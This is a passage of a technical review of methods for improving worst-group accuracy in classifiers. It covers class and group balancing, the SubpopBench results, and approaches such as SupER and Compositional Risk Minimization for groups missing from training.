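| CivilComments | ERM (no balancing) | 63.2% | 63.2% | 63.7% |
| CivilComments | ReSample | 61.0% | 68.2% | 73.3% |
| CivilComments | ReWeight | 59.3% | 69.9% | 72.5% |

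Yang and colleagues chose the settings for the last column by looking at the test results, so it isn't a fair measure of group balancing alone. Choosing settings this way raised the CelebA score by 5 points even for ERM, which ignores groups.

On Waterbirds, the choice of settings makes little difference. ReWeight gains about 3 points over ERM when it balances the classes and about 18 when it balances the groups. This fits the ratios above, since class balancing leaves each conflicting group outnumbered 19 to 1.

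On CelebA, by contrast, class balancing accounts for much of the improvement. ReSample raises WGA by 16.5 points without attribute labels. This gain cannot come from removing the correlation between sex and hair colour, because class balancing makes the measured correlation stronger. Cramér's V is 0.31 in the original data and rises to 0.48 when the two classes have equal weight, because blond hair is then common enough for the difference between the classes to count fully.

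The choice of settings also has a large effect on the CelebA results. ReWeight with balanced classes rises from 69.6% to 81.5% when the validation images have attribute labels, with no change to the algorithm. Switching to group balancing adds another 8.2 points, part of which may come from selection on the test set.

Class balancing lowers WGA on CivilComments when Yang and colleagues choose the settings by worst-class accuracy, probably because it overcorrects. ReWeight raised the mean of the two class recalls from 79.4% to 81.3%, so the lower WGA is not just a failure to train. If the test comments have the same class split as the training comments, recall rose from about 70% to 82% for toxic comments and fell from about 89% to 80% for harmless ones. The fall was probably among harmless comments that mention a group of people, because they outnumber toxic comments that mention one, but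 class balancing gives the toxic comments more total weight. A developer with attribute labels in the validation set can see this and choose settings that avoid it.

In the separate comparison of pretrained networks, DFR reached 75.4% on CheXpert with balanced classes and 72.2% with balanced groups. CheXpert has little correlation for group balancing to remove, and balancing its twelve groups uses far less data than balancing classes. If the smallest group is as rare in the validation set as in training, it has about 70 images there, so a group-balanced sample would contain roughly 800 images, compared with more than 4,000 in a class-balanced sample.

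### When class balancing helps and when it harms

Idrissi and colleagues observed in 2021 that three of the four most popular datasets for WGA have a large class imbalance. They then tested how well simple balancing works, including reweighting, which here means drawing examples from small classes or groups more often. They tuned every method, including ERM, by validation WGA.

| Method | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
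|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7% | 61.3% | 67.6% |
| Class reweighting | 82.9% | 67.5% | 68.0% |
| Class subsampling | 79.9% | 51.2% | 64.9% |
| Group reweighting | 84.3% | 72.0% | 69.6% |
| Group subsampling | 85.6% | 71.8% | 68.9% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 69.9% | 78.0% |

Averaged over these datasets and Waterbirds, class reweighting reached 76.2%. Just Train Twice (JTT), a more complicated method that trains a second model with extra weight on the first model's errors, reached 74.1%. Group subsampling reached 78.8% and group DRO reached 80.5%. Idrissi and colleagues concluded that simple balancing is competitive and recommended trying subsampling first because it is faster and remains stable during long training.

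Some of these differences are within the noise. On MultiNLI, class subsampling discards only 309 sentence pairs, probably too few to explain why its WGA was 2.7 points lower than ERM's. The 3-point gain from class reweighting on CelebA is therefore weak evidence that the method helps, and Idrissi and colleagues' statistical test found no significant difference there.

Their CelebA result seems to contradict that of Yang and colleagues, who found gains of 12 points or more from class reweighting. The results differ mainly because the ERM baseline scored 79.7% in one study and 57.6% in the other. Idrissi and colleagues also tuned the penalty on large weights, while Yang and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size for image networks. A well-chosen penalty may achieve some of what class balancing does. The two studies agree closely on CivilComments, where class reweighting gains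 6.2 points in one and 6.7 in the other when the settings are chosen by validation WGA.

The sharp drop for class subsampling on CivilComments is plausibly due to lost data. To match the number of toxic comments (30,515), the method discards about 208,000 harmless ones, or 77% of the dataset.

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) found that on CelebA and CivilComments, sampling the rare class more often or giving its loss more weight caused WGA to collapse during training. Subsampling was more stable on both datasets, though it lowers WGA on Waterbirds. *Group Robustness Under the Microscope* (Zhang, 2025) reviews these experiments along with later ones on last-layer retraining.

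According to Zhang, the collapse probably occurs because the network overfits to the smaller group within the rare class, which on CelebA is the 1,387 blond men. Balancing by repetition presents each of their photographs 5.7 times as often as a photograph of someone with darker hair. The network can memorise these images without learning to recognise other blond men.

Subsampling avoids the repetition but discards images from the common class, so it does harm if that class contains a small group, such as landbirds on water. CelebA doesn't have this problem because its common class is 52% women and 48% men, and more than 11,000 photographs of each remain after subsampling.

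The collapse may also explain why these findings differ from those of Idrissi and colleagues, who obtained 67.5% on CivilComments with class reweighting and 51.2% with subsampling. They chose the best point in training by validation WGA, so they could stop before a collapse. A developer without attribute labels has no direct way to tell when a collapse is about to happen.

LaBonte and colleagues proposed a compromise called mixture balancing. It discards part of the common class, leaving it larger than the rare class, then draws from the rare class more often to balance the classes. It beat all three standard forms of class balancing on Waterbirds and CivilComments. On CelebA it greatly reduced the collapse but did not beat subsampling.

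Class balancing also changes the effect of network size. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found in 2020 that larger models had lower worst-group accuracy (WGA) even with group weights. Zhang reports that larger pretrained networks do better if the class balancing suits the dataset. On Waterbirds with mixture balancing, WGA rose from 69.2% to 81.1% as the network grew from 3.4 million to 88 million parameters. Without class balancing, using a larger network could lower WGA by more than 10 points.

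Zhang compared last-layer retraining with ERM under several forms of class balancing and found that ERM matched it when using the best form of balancing for each dataset. Some of the advantage that earlier studies attributed to retraining may therefore have come from comparing a class-balanced method with an unbalanced baseline.

### Choosing models by their worst class

If WGA largely follows class recall, a developer should be able to find a model with high WGA without knowing any attributes. Yang and colleagues tested this by recording validation results throughout training. For each of 14 criteria, they selected the point in training with the best validation results, then compared its test WGA with the highest WGA reached at any point.

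Worst-class accuracy, the lower of the class recalls, was the closest criterion. Using it lowered WGA by an average of 2.4 points over 12 datasets, compared with 10.2 points for overall accuracy. On CheXpert, the drops were 0.4 and 30.9 points, respectively. Overall accuracy is misleading there because a network can score 90% by almost always predicting the common class.

The criterion works less well when the worst group is a small part of its class. It lost 5.0 points on CelebA, where blond men make up under 6% of the blond celebrities in the training set. A 20-point drop in accuracy on blond men would therefore lower recall for the class by only about 1 point. The criterion lost 0.8 points on Waterbirds despite the strong spurious correlation, probably because class recall on its balanced validation set gives the conflicting group half the weight.

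The drop was largest, at 6.9 points, on CXRMultisite. Yang and colleagues built this dataset from two hospitals' chest X-rays so that 90% of the patients with pneumonia come from one hospital and 90% of those without it come from the other. Fewer than 2% of the images show pneumonia, so the dataset combines an extreme class imbalance with a spurious correlation.

The published results for CXRMultisite are inconsistent, however, so the exact figures deserve little weight. ERM's WGA is 50.1% in the main results but 0% when Yang and colleagues chose the settings by test WGA, which should have raised it. MIMICNotes, where the task is to predict deaths from clinical notes, has the same problem, with WGAs of 80.4% and 18.7% respectively. The 0% result is at least what we would expect from a classifier that never predicts pneumonia, as are the model's average accuracy of 98.3% and the 50.0% mean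 of its two recalls.

### The cost in precision

Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher WGA tend to have lower precision for their worst class, and they describe this as a fundamental trade-off. For a rare class it follows from simple arithmetic. If the class makes up a share $\pi$ of the data, its recall is $r$ and the recall of the other class is $s$, then

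$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)(1-s)}.$$

On CheXpert, $\pi$ is about 0.1. Focal loss has recalls of about 47% for the rare class and 94% for the common one, which gives a precision of 47%. With ReWeight, both recalls are about 79%, and precision drops to 29%. These calculated precisions are close to the measured 44.7% and 28.6%. The ReWeight model finds many more examples of the rare class, but it also mislabels about a fifth of the common class, which is nine times as large.

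The consequences depend on what the rare class is. In CheXpert it is presumably "no finding", since most scans in a hospital collection come from patients who are ill. If so, about seven in ten of the scans that ReWeight marks as healthy would show an illness. The rise in WGA from 42% to 74% would not show this.

Balancing can also distort a model's probabilities. Training with equal class weights on a 90-to-10 dataset multiplies the odds of the rare class by 9 relative to the true proportions. On CelebA, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 3.3 points with ERM to 7.9 with group-balanced ReWeight. Worst-class precision fell from 76.4% to 63.2%, while worst-group accuracy rose from 62.6% to 89.7%.

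On Waterbirds, WGA and precision rose together. Group-balanced ReWeight increased worst-class precision from 60.7% to 77.5% and AUROC from 91.0% to 95.8%. Predicting the rare class more readily would not by itself improve AUROC, so something else must have changed. Relying less on the background would explain the improvement, because the background misleads the model about both classes in the test set. The trade-off is therefore strongest where WGA rises mainly because recall of a rare class rises.

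### When scarcity leads to a shortcut

A rare class can make a model less likely to predict that class. If there are too few examples, the model may also rely on an attribute instead of learning the class's core features. Hackstein and Bender tested this in 2025 on Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of microscope images of tissue from several hospitals.

They kept 100 images in the rare class and took 90% of them from one hospital, which supplied only 10% of the common class. The hospital was therefore a confounder, an attribute correlated with the label for reasons unrelated to the disease. They then varied the common class from 100 images to 3,000 and drew both classes equally often during training. They measured average accuracy over the four groups, which is less sensitive to a single bad group than worst-group accuracy (WGA).

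The average was lowest with 100 images in each class. According to Hackstein and Bender, the network then relied partly on colour saturation, which differs between hospitals, instead of the colour differences that indicate the label. When the common class had moderately more images, the network's features separated the four groups better and the average rose. The average fell again when the common class had 3,000 images, which they attribute to the severe imbalance.

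The lowest score came from equal classes, so the cause must be the small number of images rather than the class ratio. Adding images to the common class kept its hospital shares constant but increased the number of images on which the shortcut fails. When the common class grew from 100 images to 1,000, the number from the hospital that supplies most of the rare class rose from 10 to 100, and the network can less easily memorise 100 exceptions. The rare class still has only 10 images from other hospitals, which may be why adding more common-class images stopped helping.

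The correlation was part of the experiment's design, so the result supports the claim that a network relies more on an existing correlation when it has few examples. It does not prove that scarcity can create a correlation, as Hackstein and Bender's calculation suggests for very small classes.

Their other experiments support the same conclusion about the number of examples. They removed the hospital confounder and measured F1, which combines precision and recall. Ordinary training scored 85.3% with 100 tumour images and 3,000 others, and 92.0% with 200 tumour images and 2,000 others, even though the second set had fewer images in total.

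Since extra rare examples may be hard to obtain, Hackstein and Bender also tried to extract more information from the existing ones. Their method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, works in four steps:

1. Train a classifier on the imbalanced data.
2. Alter some of the images just enough to reverse the classifier's predictions.
3. Ask an expert for the correct label of each altered image. If the label has not changed, the classifier has responded to an irrelevant feature.
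4. Train the classifier further on the original and altered images with the expert's labels.

With 100 images in the rare class and 1,000 in the other, the method raised F1 on Camelyon17 from 87.8% with class-balanced batches to 92.0%. For recognising smiles in CelebA photographs, F1 rose from 77.6% to 89.6%. With 200 rare images, the gains were smaller, at 0.9 and 3.0 points respectively. But the "expert" in these experiments was another network, which Hackstein and Bender had trained on plentiful, well-balanced data. The method therefore added information that was missing from the imbalanced training set, which reweighting that set cannot do.

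## When an attribute or combination is missing from training

Hackstein and Bender's rare class still had 100 training images. When a group has none, there is nothing to resample or reweight, and a model can classify the group correctly only by using what it learned from other groups or from another source. How hard this is depends on whether the attribute value itself is new or only its pairing with the label.

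### New values and new combinations

Suppose a model has trained on birds on land and on water, and the test set also includes birds on snow. Snow is a new attribute value that never appeared with either label in training, so the model has not learned to associate it with one of them, and errors may fall on both classes. These errors can still be frequent, as Kirichenko and colleagues found when they trained a network on images with grey backgrounds and tested it on ordinary images.

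Now suppose the training set has landbirds on both backgrounds but waterbirds only on water. Land and waterbirds both occur in training, but every bird on land is a landbird, so the ideal classifier can rule out "waterbird" for any image with a land background. Its errors on the missing group are therefore predictable, because it assigns the label that always accompanied that background in training.

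### What the three benchmark datasets test

Yang and colleagues put both cases under "attribute generalization", and SubpopBench has three datasets in this category. They differ in what is missing.

| Dataset | Training images | Test images | Missing from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICO++ | 60 classes in six contexts, without the rarest pairings | all pairings of class and context | combinations |
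| ImageNetBG | nine classes on their original backgrounds | the same classes on exchanged backgrounds | the test backgrounds, and probably many combinations |
| Living17 | some subclasses of 17 classes of living things | other subclasses of the same classes | subclasses |

All six contexts in NICO++ are common in training, so no attribute value is new at test time. Even so, *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) describes it as a dataset "with a focus on unseen attributes during testing".

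ImageNetBG has no labels for its backgrounds, so we cannot tell from the data how often a test image shows an unfamiliar kind of background and how often it shows a familiar kind behind the wrong object.

Living17 differs more from the usual setting. In a class of bears, for example, a model might train on some species and be tested on others. Because the animal changes, a model that ignores the background could still fail. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an "attribute" is hard to define here. They also trained their Living17 models from random weights, but started their other image models from pretrained weights. This is probably because Living17 consists of ImageNet photographs, so a network pretrained on ImageNet would already have seen the test subclasses.

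Without attribute labels, the groups in ImageNetBG and Living17 are simply the classes. "Worst-group accuracy" on these two datasets is the lowest class recall.

### Why balancing cannot fill an empty group

Group reweighting and group DRO cannot act on a group with no training examples, because the group has no loss to multiply or to compare with the losses of other groups.

Balancing the remaining groups does not remove the correlation. If waterbirds on land are missing and the other three groups are equal in size, half the birds on water are waterbirds, but no birds on land are. Cramér's V is then 0.5, higher than in the original CelebA data.

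Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Compositional Risk Minimization* by removing one group from the training and validation sets, leaving the test set unchanged, and averaging the results over every choice of group. On Waterbirds, group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 87.3% to 42.3%, about the same as ERM's 43.0%. On MultiNLI, ERM's fell from 68.0% to 7.5%. Group DRO kept a large advantage over ERM on CelebA (67.8% against 39.0%), presumably because it still corrected the imbalance between the remaining groups.

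SubpopBench seems to offer weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In 2023, Yang and colleagues found that balancing lowered the average WGA on their three datasets by 0.4 points, whether applied to the features or the final layer. But the classes in these datasets are equal or nearly equal in size, so if the attributes were unknown, there was again almost nothing to balance.

### Waterbirds with a perfect correlation

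When every waterbird is on water and every landbird on land, two of the four groups are empty. Class balancing and group balancing are then the same operation, and it leaves the correlation perfect.

When each bird class appears only on its own background, the training set fits two tasks equally well. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* illustrates this with a thought experiment: if the task were to classify the background instead of the bird, every image would keep the same numerical label. More images of the same two groups would not help, since they would fit both tasks too. The developer has to supply some information about what the label refers to.

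The method in that 2025 paper, SupER, takes this information from the superclass, a broader category that covers all the labels. For Waterbirds the superclass is "bird". SupER works as follows:

1. A network compresses each image into a list of features that should vary independently, and divides the list into two parts.
2. Two classifiers learn to predict the label, each from one part.
3. CLIP receives a text prompt naming the superclass and produces a map of the image regions that match it. A training penalty pushes the first classifier to use these regions and the second to use the rest of the image.
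4. At test time, only the first classifier makes predictions.

The prompt refers only to a "bird", so CLIP does not have to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. This limits the influence of any associations CLIP has between waterbirds and water.

The table compares SupER with other methods on the usual and perfectly correlated versions of Waterbirds. GALS is an earlier method that also uses a vision-language model to guide attention, and CnC was the best of the other methods that need no attribute labels. The last row is a reference, with backgrounds removed in both training and testing.

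| Method | Needs attribute labels | WGA, 95% correlation | WGA, 100% correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 64.9% | 46.4% |
| GALS | no | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| CnC | no | 86.5% | 62.1% |
| SupER | no | 84.4% | 79.7% |
| Group reweighting | yes | 89.3% | 56.4% |
| Group DRO | yes | 87.2% | 56.5% |
| DFR | yes | 89.7% | 48.2% |
| ERM without backgrounds | no | 85.6% | 83.0% |

Under the perfect correlation, SupER comes within 3.3 points of the reference. Its accuracy has a standard deviation of 4 points across the four groups, compared with 28 for ERM. The methods that use attribute labels lose more than 30 points when the correlation becomes perfect, because the labels provide no information about groups missing from training.

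DFR probably scored only 48.2% because the images used to refit the final layer also lacked the two groups missing from training. Its features were not necessarily poor, since Kirichenko and colleagues' network could recognise birds against a grey background even after training on a perfect correlation.

SupER also did well on Spawrious, a set of six tasks with dogs on different backgrounds, in which some test groups are missing from training. It averaged 82.9% WGA, compared with 64.9% for ERM and 67.9% for group reweighting. In three of the tasks, group reweighting scored exactly the same as ERM, as we would expect if the groups present in training are equal in size.

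SupER's performance depends on the quality of the outside information it uses. Changing the prompt from "dog" to "animal" lowered its average on Spawrious by 4.8 points, and using several prompts instead of one lowered it by about 2.5 points. The method also depends on the label and the attribute occupying different parts of the image. A map of image regions separates a bird from a lake more easily than it separates hair colour from sex in a portrait.

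### The SubpopBench results

The table shows the average and standard deviation of WGA over three runs, using 2023 results with attributes unknown in both training and validation. The last column shows how many of the 16 other algorithms scored higher than ERM.

| Dataset | ERM | Best algorithm | Algorithms above ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetBG | 76.8 ± 0.9% | CRT, 78.2 ± 0.5% | 6 |
| NICO++ | 35.0 ± 4.1% | DFR, 38.0 ± 3.8% | 2 |
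| Living17 | 27.7 ± 1.1% | ReWeightCRT, 33.1 ± 0.1% | 8 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the field has made no progress on this mechanism. Balancing cannot explain the apparent exception, ReWeightCRT's gain on Living17, because the method refits the final layer with class weights, which are all the same for Living17's equal classes. The extra stage of training probably accounts for the gain. ReSample also scored 31.4%, 3.7 points above ERM, although drawing equally from equal classes should make no difference. Gains of this size can evidently come from details of training unrelated to the missing subclasses.

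DFR leads on NICO++, but it had examples of pairings that most of the other methods never saw in training. Yang and colleagues kept the rare pairings in the validation set, and DFR fits its final layer to that set. Even with this advantage, its gain over ERM is smaller than the variation between runs.

### The lowest of 360 scores

With 60 classes and six contexts, NICO++ has 360 groups, so its WGA is the lowest of 360 accuracies, each measured on at most 50 images. The lowest of so many measurements is usually low partly by chance.

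Suppose a model is right 84% of the time on every group, close to the average accuracy of most algorithms on NICO++. With 50 test images per group, it would average 8 errors per group, but the worst of the 360 groups would have about 16 by chance. The expected WGA is therefore about 67%, even though no group is harder than any other.

The actual scores are much lower, and some of them cannot come from a group of 50 images. CRT and ReWeightCRT both have a WGA of 33.3% with a standard deviation of zero. In a group of 50, 16 correct answers give 32% and 17 give 34%. A score of exactly one third requires a group size divisible by three, and ReWeight's 25.0%, also with zero deviation, requires one divisible by four.

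Some groups must have fewer than 50 images, because the test set has 17,483 images and would have 18,000 if every group had 50. The shortfall of 517 allows at most 11 groups with five images or fewer, but the published totals do not show how it is distributed. A few tiny groups would be enough to determine the score. If there were 11 groups of three images, a model with 84% accuracy would have a 54% chance of getting at least two images wrong in at least one group.

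The zero deviation means that three training runs classified the same number of images correctly in their worst groups. The scores are still imprecise, and new test images could give different results. For a group of six images with two classified correctly, the 95% confidence interval for the true accuracy runs from about 4% to 78%, and a single image changes the score by 17 points.

With known attributes, CRT and ReWeightCRT had almost the same average accuracy on NICO++, 85.2% and 85.0%, but their WGAs were 43.3% and 23.3%. Four other algorithms had a WGA of exactly 40.0% in all three runs, which again suggests that one or a few very small groups determine the score. The average accuracy over all the pairings missing from training would be a much steadier measure of how well a model handles them.

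### Inferring a missing combination from the others

Mahajan and colleagues designed Compositional Risk Minimization (CRM) for missing combinations. It assumes that the label and the attribute each make a separate contribution to what an image looks like:

$$p(x\mid y,a)=\frac{1}{Z(y,a)}\exp\big(-E_1(x,y)-E_2(x,a)\big).$$

The energy $E_1$ is low when image $x$ fits label $y$, and $E_2$ is low when it fits attribute $a$. The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The two energies can be almost any functions, but no energy may depend on both the label and the attribute. A posture that waterbirds adopt only on land would violate this assumption.

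If waterbirds on land are missing, their total energy follows from the other three groups:

$$E(\text{waterbird, land})=E(\text{landbird, land})+E(\text{waterbird, water})-E(\text{landbird, water}).$$

The landbird and water terms cancel, leaving the waterbird and land terms. Mahajan and colleagues prove that CRM gives the ideal prediction for every combination that can be built this way, as a weighted sum of existing groups with weights that add up to 1. They also prove that the guarantee cannot extend to other combinations.

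This excludes the perfectly correlated version of Waterbirds. Any weighted sum of landbirds on land and waterbirds on water contains as much of "water" as of "waterbird", so it cannot produce a waterbird on land. CRM also cannot handle a new attribute value, because no existing group contains its energy. But with $k$ labels and $l$ attribute values, $k+l-1$ pairings are sufficient in principle if they are chosen to overlap enough. That is three of the four pairings in Waterbirds and 65 of the 360 in NICO++.

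CRM has four steps:

1. Train a network to predict the label and the attribute together. The score of each group is the sum of a label term and an attribute term, plus the logarithm of the group's share of the training data, minus a learned constant for the group.
2. Compute new constants for all groups, including the missing ones, by averaging over the training images. These constants estimate $\log Z$.
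3. At test time, replace the training shares with equal shares for all groups.
4. Add up the probabilities of the groups with the same label, and predict the label with the highest total.

The table shows WGA with one group missing (averaged over which group is missing) and with all groups present. Logit correction, an existing method, adjusts a classifier's scores for the group proportions. For NICO++, Mahajan and colleagues used the pairings already missing from training and also removed them from the validation set.

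| Dataset | ERM, group missing | Group DRO, group missing | Logit correction, group missing | CRM, group missing | Group DRO, all present | CRM, all present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 43.0% | 42.3% | 75.5% | 78.7% | 87.3% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 39.0% | 67.8% | 57.4% | 81.8% | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| MetaShift | 60.5% | 63.8% | 68.2% | 73.4% | 80.7% | 74.7% |
| MultiNLI | 7.5% | 34.3% | 54.3% | 58.7% | 57.0% | 74.7% |
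| CivilComments | 55.9% | 61.6% | 65.7% | 67.9% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| NICO++ | 35.3% | 36.7% | 35.3% | 40.3% | 33.7% | 39.0% |

When a group is missing from training, CRM has the highest score on every dataset, though its lead on NICO++ is within the noise, with a standard error of 4.3 points. When all groups are present, group DRO does better on three of the six datasets, so CRM is not better in general. The missing-group scores are averages over the choice of missing group, and for the least favourable choice on MultiNLI, CRM reached only 31.0%.

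The second step is essential because training never adjusts the constant of a missing group, so without this step that group's score is arbitrary. When Mahajan and colleagues kept the constants from training and changed only the group shares, WGA fell from 78.7% to 55.7% on Waterbirds and from 58.7% to 30.4% on MultiNLI.

CRM requires attribute labels for the training images and enough overlap between groups. SupER requires neither, but someone must name the superclass, and a second model must be able to find it in the image.

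### Larger pretraining sets

A group that is missing from the training set may still occur in the pretraining images. Collections of millions of photographs probably include ducks on grass and gulls on car parks, so a network can learn what such birds look like during pretraining.

The table adds DFR and NICO++ to Yang and colleagues' 2023 comparison of pretraining datasets, with attributes unknown. All the networks are vision transformers (ViT-B) with supervised pretraining, and the Instagram dataset uses hashtags as labels.

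| Pretraining images | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, DFR | NICO++, ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1.2 million | 49.4% | 81.2% | 33.3% |
| Larger ImageNet, 14 million | 69.9% | 88.9% | 50.0% |
| Instagram, 3.6 billion | 82.7% | 88.6% | 50.0% |

The benefit of DFR on Waterbirds shrank from 31.8 points with the smallest collection to 5.9 with the largest, as ERM improved without any correction for groups or classes. But Waterbirds has examples of every group, so ERM's gain there does not measure performance on missing groups. NICO++ lacks some combinations, but the repeated score of exactly 50.0% may again depend on a few images.

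The improvement must depend on the kind of supervision or the content of the images, not only on the amount of pretraining data. On Waterbirds with ERM, CLIP networks of the same design scored 45.2% when pretrained on 2.3 billion image-text pairs and 26.5% when pretrained on CLIP's original 400 million. Both scores were lower than that of the network pretrained on 1.2 million labelled photographs.

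## Whether a method that helps one mechanism helps the others

Pretraining on larger datasets raised scores both on Waterbirds, which has a strong spurious correlation, and on NICO++, which lacks some combinations of class and context. Three large studies have tested whether other methods also work across mechanisms, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Wiles and colleagues (2021) found no method that was best on every dataset and shift. Yang and colleagues (2023) concluded that existing algorithms help consistently under spurious correlation and class imbalance, help little under attribute imbalance and don't help with unseen attributes. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, found that a method that helps under one shift tends to help under others.

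### Balancing the features or the classifier

Yang and colleagues split each network into a feature extractor and a final classifier. They trained each part with ordinary training, by sampling all groups equally often, or by weighting each example by the inverse of its group's size. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy (WGA) compared with ERM, in percentage points, averaged over the datasets they had assigned to each mechanism.

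| Part of the network they balanced | Spurious correlation | Class imbalance | Attribute imbalance | Unseen attribute or combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature extractor | −0.3 | −0.2 | +1.1 | −0.4 |
| Classifier | +8.1 | +11.9 | 0.0 | −0.4 |

They conclude that ERM's features are good enough under spurious correlation and class imbalance, but that attribute imbalance calls for better features. The claim about attribute imbalance depends on a gain of 1.1 points, but ERM's score on MultiNLI, one of the datasets with attribute imbalance, has a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs.

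All four columns probably show only the effect of class balancing, because the attributes are unknown in the paper's default setting and the description of the experiment mentions no other setting. The zero and the small losses in the last two columns are therefore weak evidence that balancing the attribute would fail.

### Datasets with more than one mechanism

When attributes were unknown, the two algorithms with the highest average worst-group accuracy across all 12 datasets were DFR (66.2%) and CRT (66.1%), both of which refit the final layer. ERM averaged 59.9%. CheXpert alone accounts for nearly half of each method's total gain over ERM.

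Yang and colleagues assigned each dataset to its dominant mechanism, although they list half of the datasets under two or more. The table below shows the gains over ERM, recalculated from their published scores in two ways. The first pair of columns averages over every dataset they list under a mechanism, and the second pair averages only over the datasets they list under that mechanism alone.

| Mechanism | CRT, all listed datasets | DFR, all listed datasets | CRT, datasets with this mechanism alone | DFR, datasets with this mechanism alone |
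|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | +8.0 | +11.5 | +1.0 | −0.7 |
| Attribute imbalance | +7.6 | +9.3 | −0.8 | −2.1 |
| Class imbalance | +10.0 | +12.1 | +3.0 | −0.2 |
| Unseen attribute or combination | +1.0 | −0.3 | +2.4 | −1.9 |

In the first pair of columns, both methods seem to help almost as much under attribute imbalance as under spurious correlation. In the second pair, nearly all the benefit disappears. CheXpert strongly affects the first pair because it counts towards both attribute and class imbalance, and both methods gained more than 30 points on it.

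The second pair of columns is based on only six datasets. MetaShift, a set of photos of cats and dogs indoors or outdoors, is the only one with a spurious correlation alone, and MIMICNotes is the only one with class imbalance alone. ERM scores above 80% on both, which leaves less room for improvement. The published MIMICNotes results are also inconsistent between settings.

Still, the pattern is consistent with the effects of class balancing. The gains under spurious correlation come almost entirely from Waterbirds, CelebA and CXRMultisite, which all have unequal classes as well as a spurious correlation. DFR also benefits from the balanced validation set of Waterbirds. The results without attributes are therefore good evidence that methods can correct class imbalance, but much weaker evidence that they can correct a spurious correlation. With known attributes, group balancing raised WGA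 on Waterbirds far more than class balancing did, so methods can correct a spurious correlation too, but they need information about attributes that class balancing does not use.

### One constructed shift at a time

Wiles and colleagues avoided mixed datasets by constructing each shift themselves. They chose a label and one attribute for each of six image datasets. Four contain simple objects, such as coloured shapes. The other two are Camelyon17, which contains tissue images, and iWildCam, which contains photographs from wildlife cameras. To create a spurious correlation, they trained on all the images in which label and attribute matched, plus a limited number without the correlation. For low-data drift, their term for rare attribute values, they limited the number of images with those values. For unseen data shift, they removed some attribute values completely.

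The test set contained all combinations equally often, and the score was average accuracy. The table shows which methods did best on the combined results from all datasets.

| Shift | Most consistent methods | Other methods that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | learned augmentation with CycleGAN | ImageNet pretraining, standard augmentation |
| Low-data drift | ImageNet pretraining | CycleGAN, standard augmentation, most methods for learning invariant features |
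| Unseen data shift | ImageNet pretraining, standard augmentation | CycleGAN, other augmentations, DANN |

Standard augmentation makes simple changes to the training images, such as cropping them. CycleGAN is an image-generating network that learns to change an attribute while leaving the rest of the image alone, such as turning a red heart blue. Its success under spurious correlation probably comes from creating the conflicting examples that the training set lacks. DANN trains a network's features so that a second network cannot infer the attribute from them.

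Results varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. Under unseen data shift, pretraining was among the best methods overall, but augmentation or DANN did best on Camelyon17, and a different kind of network did best on iWildCam. Random colour changes were essential on two datasets of simple objects but harmful on Camelyon17, probably because colour helps identify a tumour.

Results also depend on which attribute is being predicted. Wiles and colleagues found that methods differed in accuracy when the task was to recognise the shape of an object in an unseen colour, but on the same dataset every method generalised perfectly when the task was to recognise the colour of an unseen shape. Both tasks had the same type of shift, so knowing the mechanism would not have been enough to predict which methods help.

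The study also cannot show how much balancing contributes, because the baseline networks were already trained on examples drawn more often from rare parts of the data. It shows what other methods add to that balancing.

### Several shifts at once

Jeon and colleagues extended this design to combinations of shifts, training more than 100,000 models to test 26 algorithms on eight datasets. Five of the datasets have labels for several attributes, so they could choose one label and three attributes and give each attribute a different shift. For example, the colour of an object might be correlated with its shape while some background colours are missing from training.

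This gives 33 cases per dataset. Nine have a single shift, since each of the three shifts can affect any of the three attributes. Another 18 combine two shifts, since each of the three possible pairs has six arrangements. The last six combine all three shifts. Jeon and colleagues did not change the shifts in the remaining datasets, which are iWildCam, Camelyon17 and the satellite images of fMoW.

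Accuracy usually fell with each added shift. The one exception was adding a rare or unseen attribute value to a spurious correlation, which made almost no difference. A spurious correlation alone was harder than the other two shifts combined.

The exception may be due to the strength of the correlation, which only 1% of the training images contradicted. Suppose a dataset has three shapes and three colours, and each shape has its own colour in training. If all nine combinations are equally common at test, a model that uses only colour gets a third of the images right. This is no better than guessing, so a further shift cannot lower its accuracy much. With a weaker correlation, spurious correlation might not have been the hardest shift.

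Every combination in the study also uses different attributes for different mechanisms. In Waterbirds, a single attribute, the background, is both correlated with the label and unevenly distributed, and the classes are imbalanced too. The study does not test how mechanisms interact when they overlap in this way.

To show that gains carry over, Jeon and colleagues compare each method's change in accuracy under every shift. Methods designed for one shift often helped under the others. Standard augmentations gave the clearest gains, but they also raised accuracy when there was no shift. A method that only makes the network better at recognising objects will help under every shift without correcting any of them.

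The table shows average accuracy over all shifts. PnD is a method for removing spurious correlations, and L2D learns its own image alterations.

| Method | Constructed shifts, random starting weights | Constructed shifts, pretrained | Natural shifts, random starting weights | Natural shifts, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-18 | 62.4% | 81.5% | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| Average of four augmentations | 69.8% | 83.7% | 51.2% | 68.3% |
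| L2D | 66.4% | 82.6% | 52.7% | 68.2% |
| PnD | 68.2% | 77.7% | 50.0% | 60.3% |
| Group DRO | 63.3% | 81.2% | 48.2% | 64.4% |

Pretraining raised the plain network's accuracy by 19 points on the constructed shifts, more than any algorithm did. It also changed which algorithms were useful. PnD raised accuracy by almost 6 points when the network started from random weights but lowered it by almost 4 when the network was pretrained. On the natural datasets, augmentation helped only the pretrained networks. A method that helps on more than one shift may therefore stop helping when the network's initial weights change.

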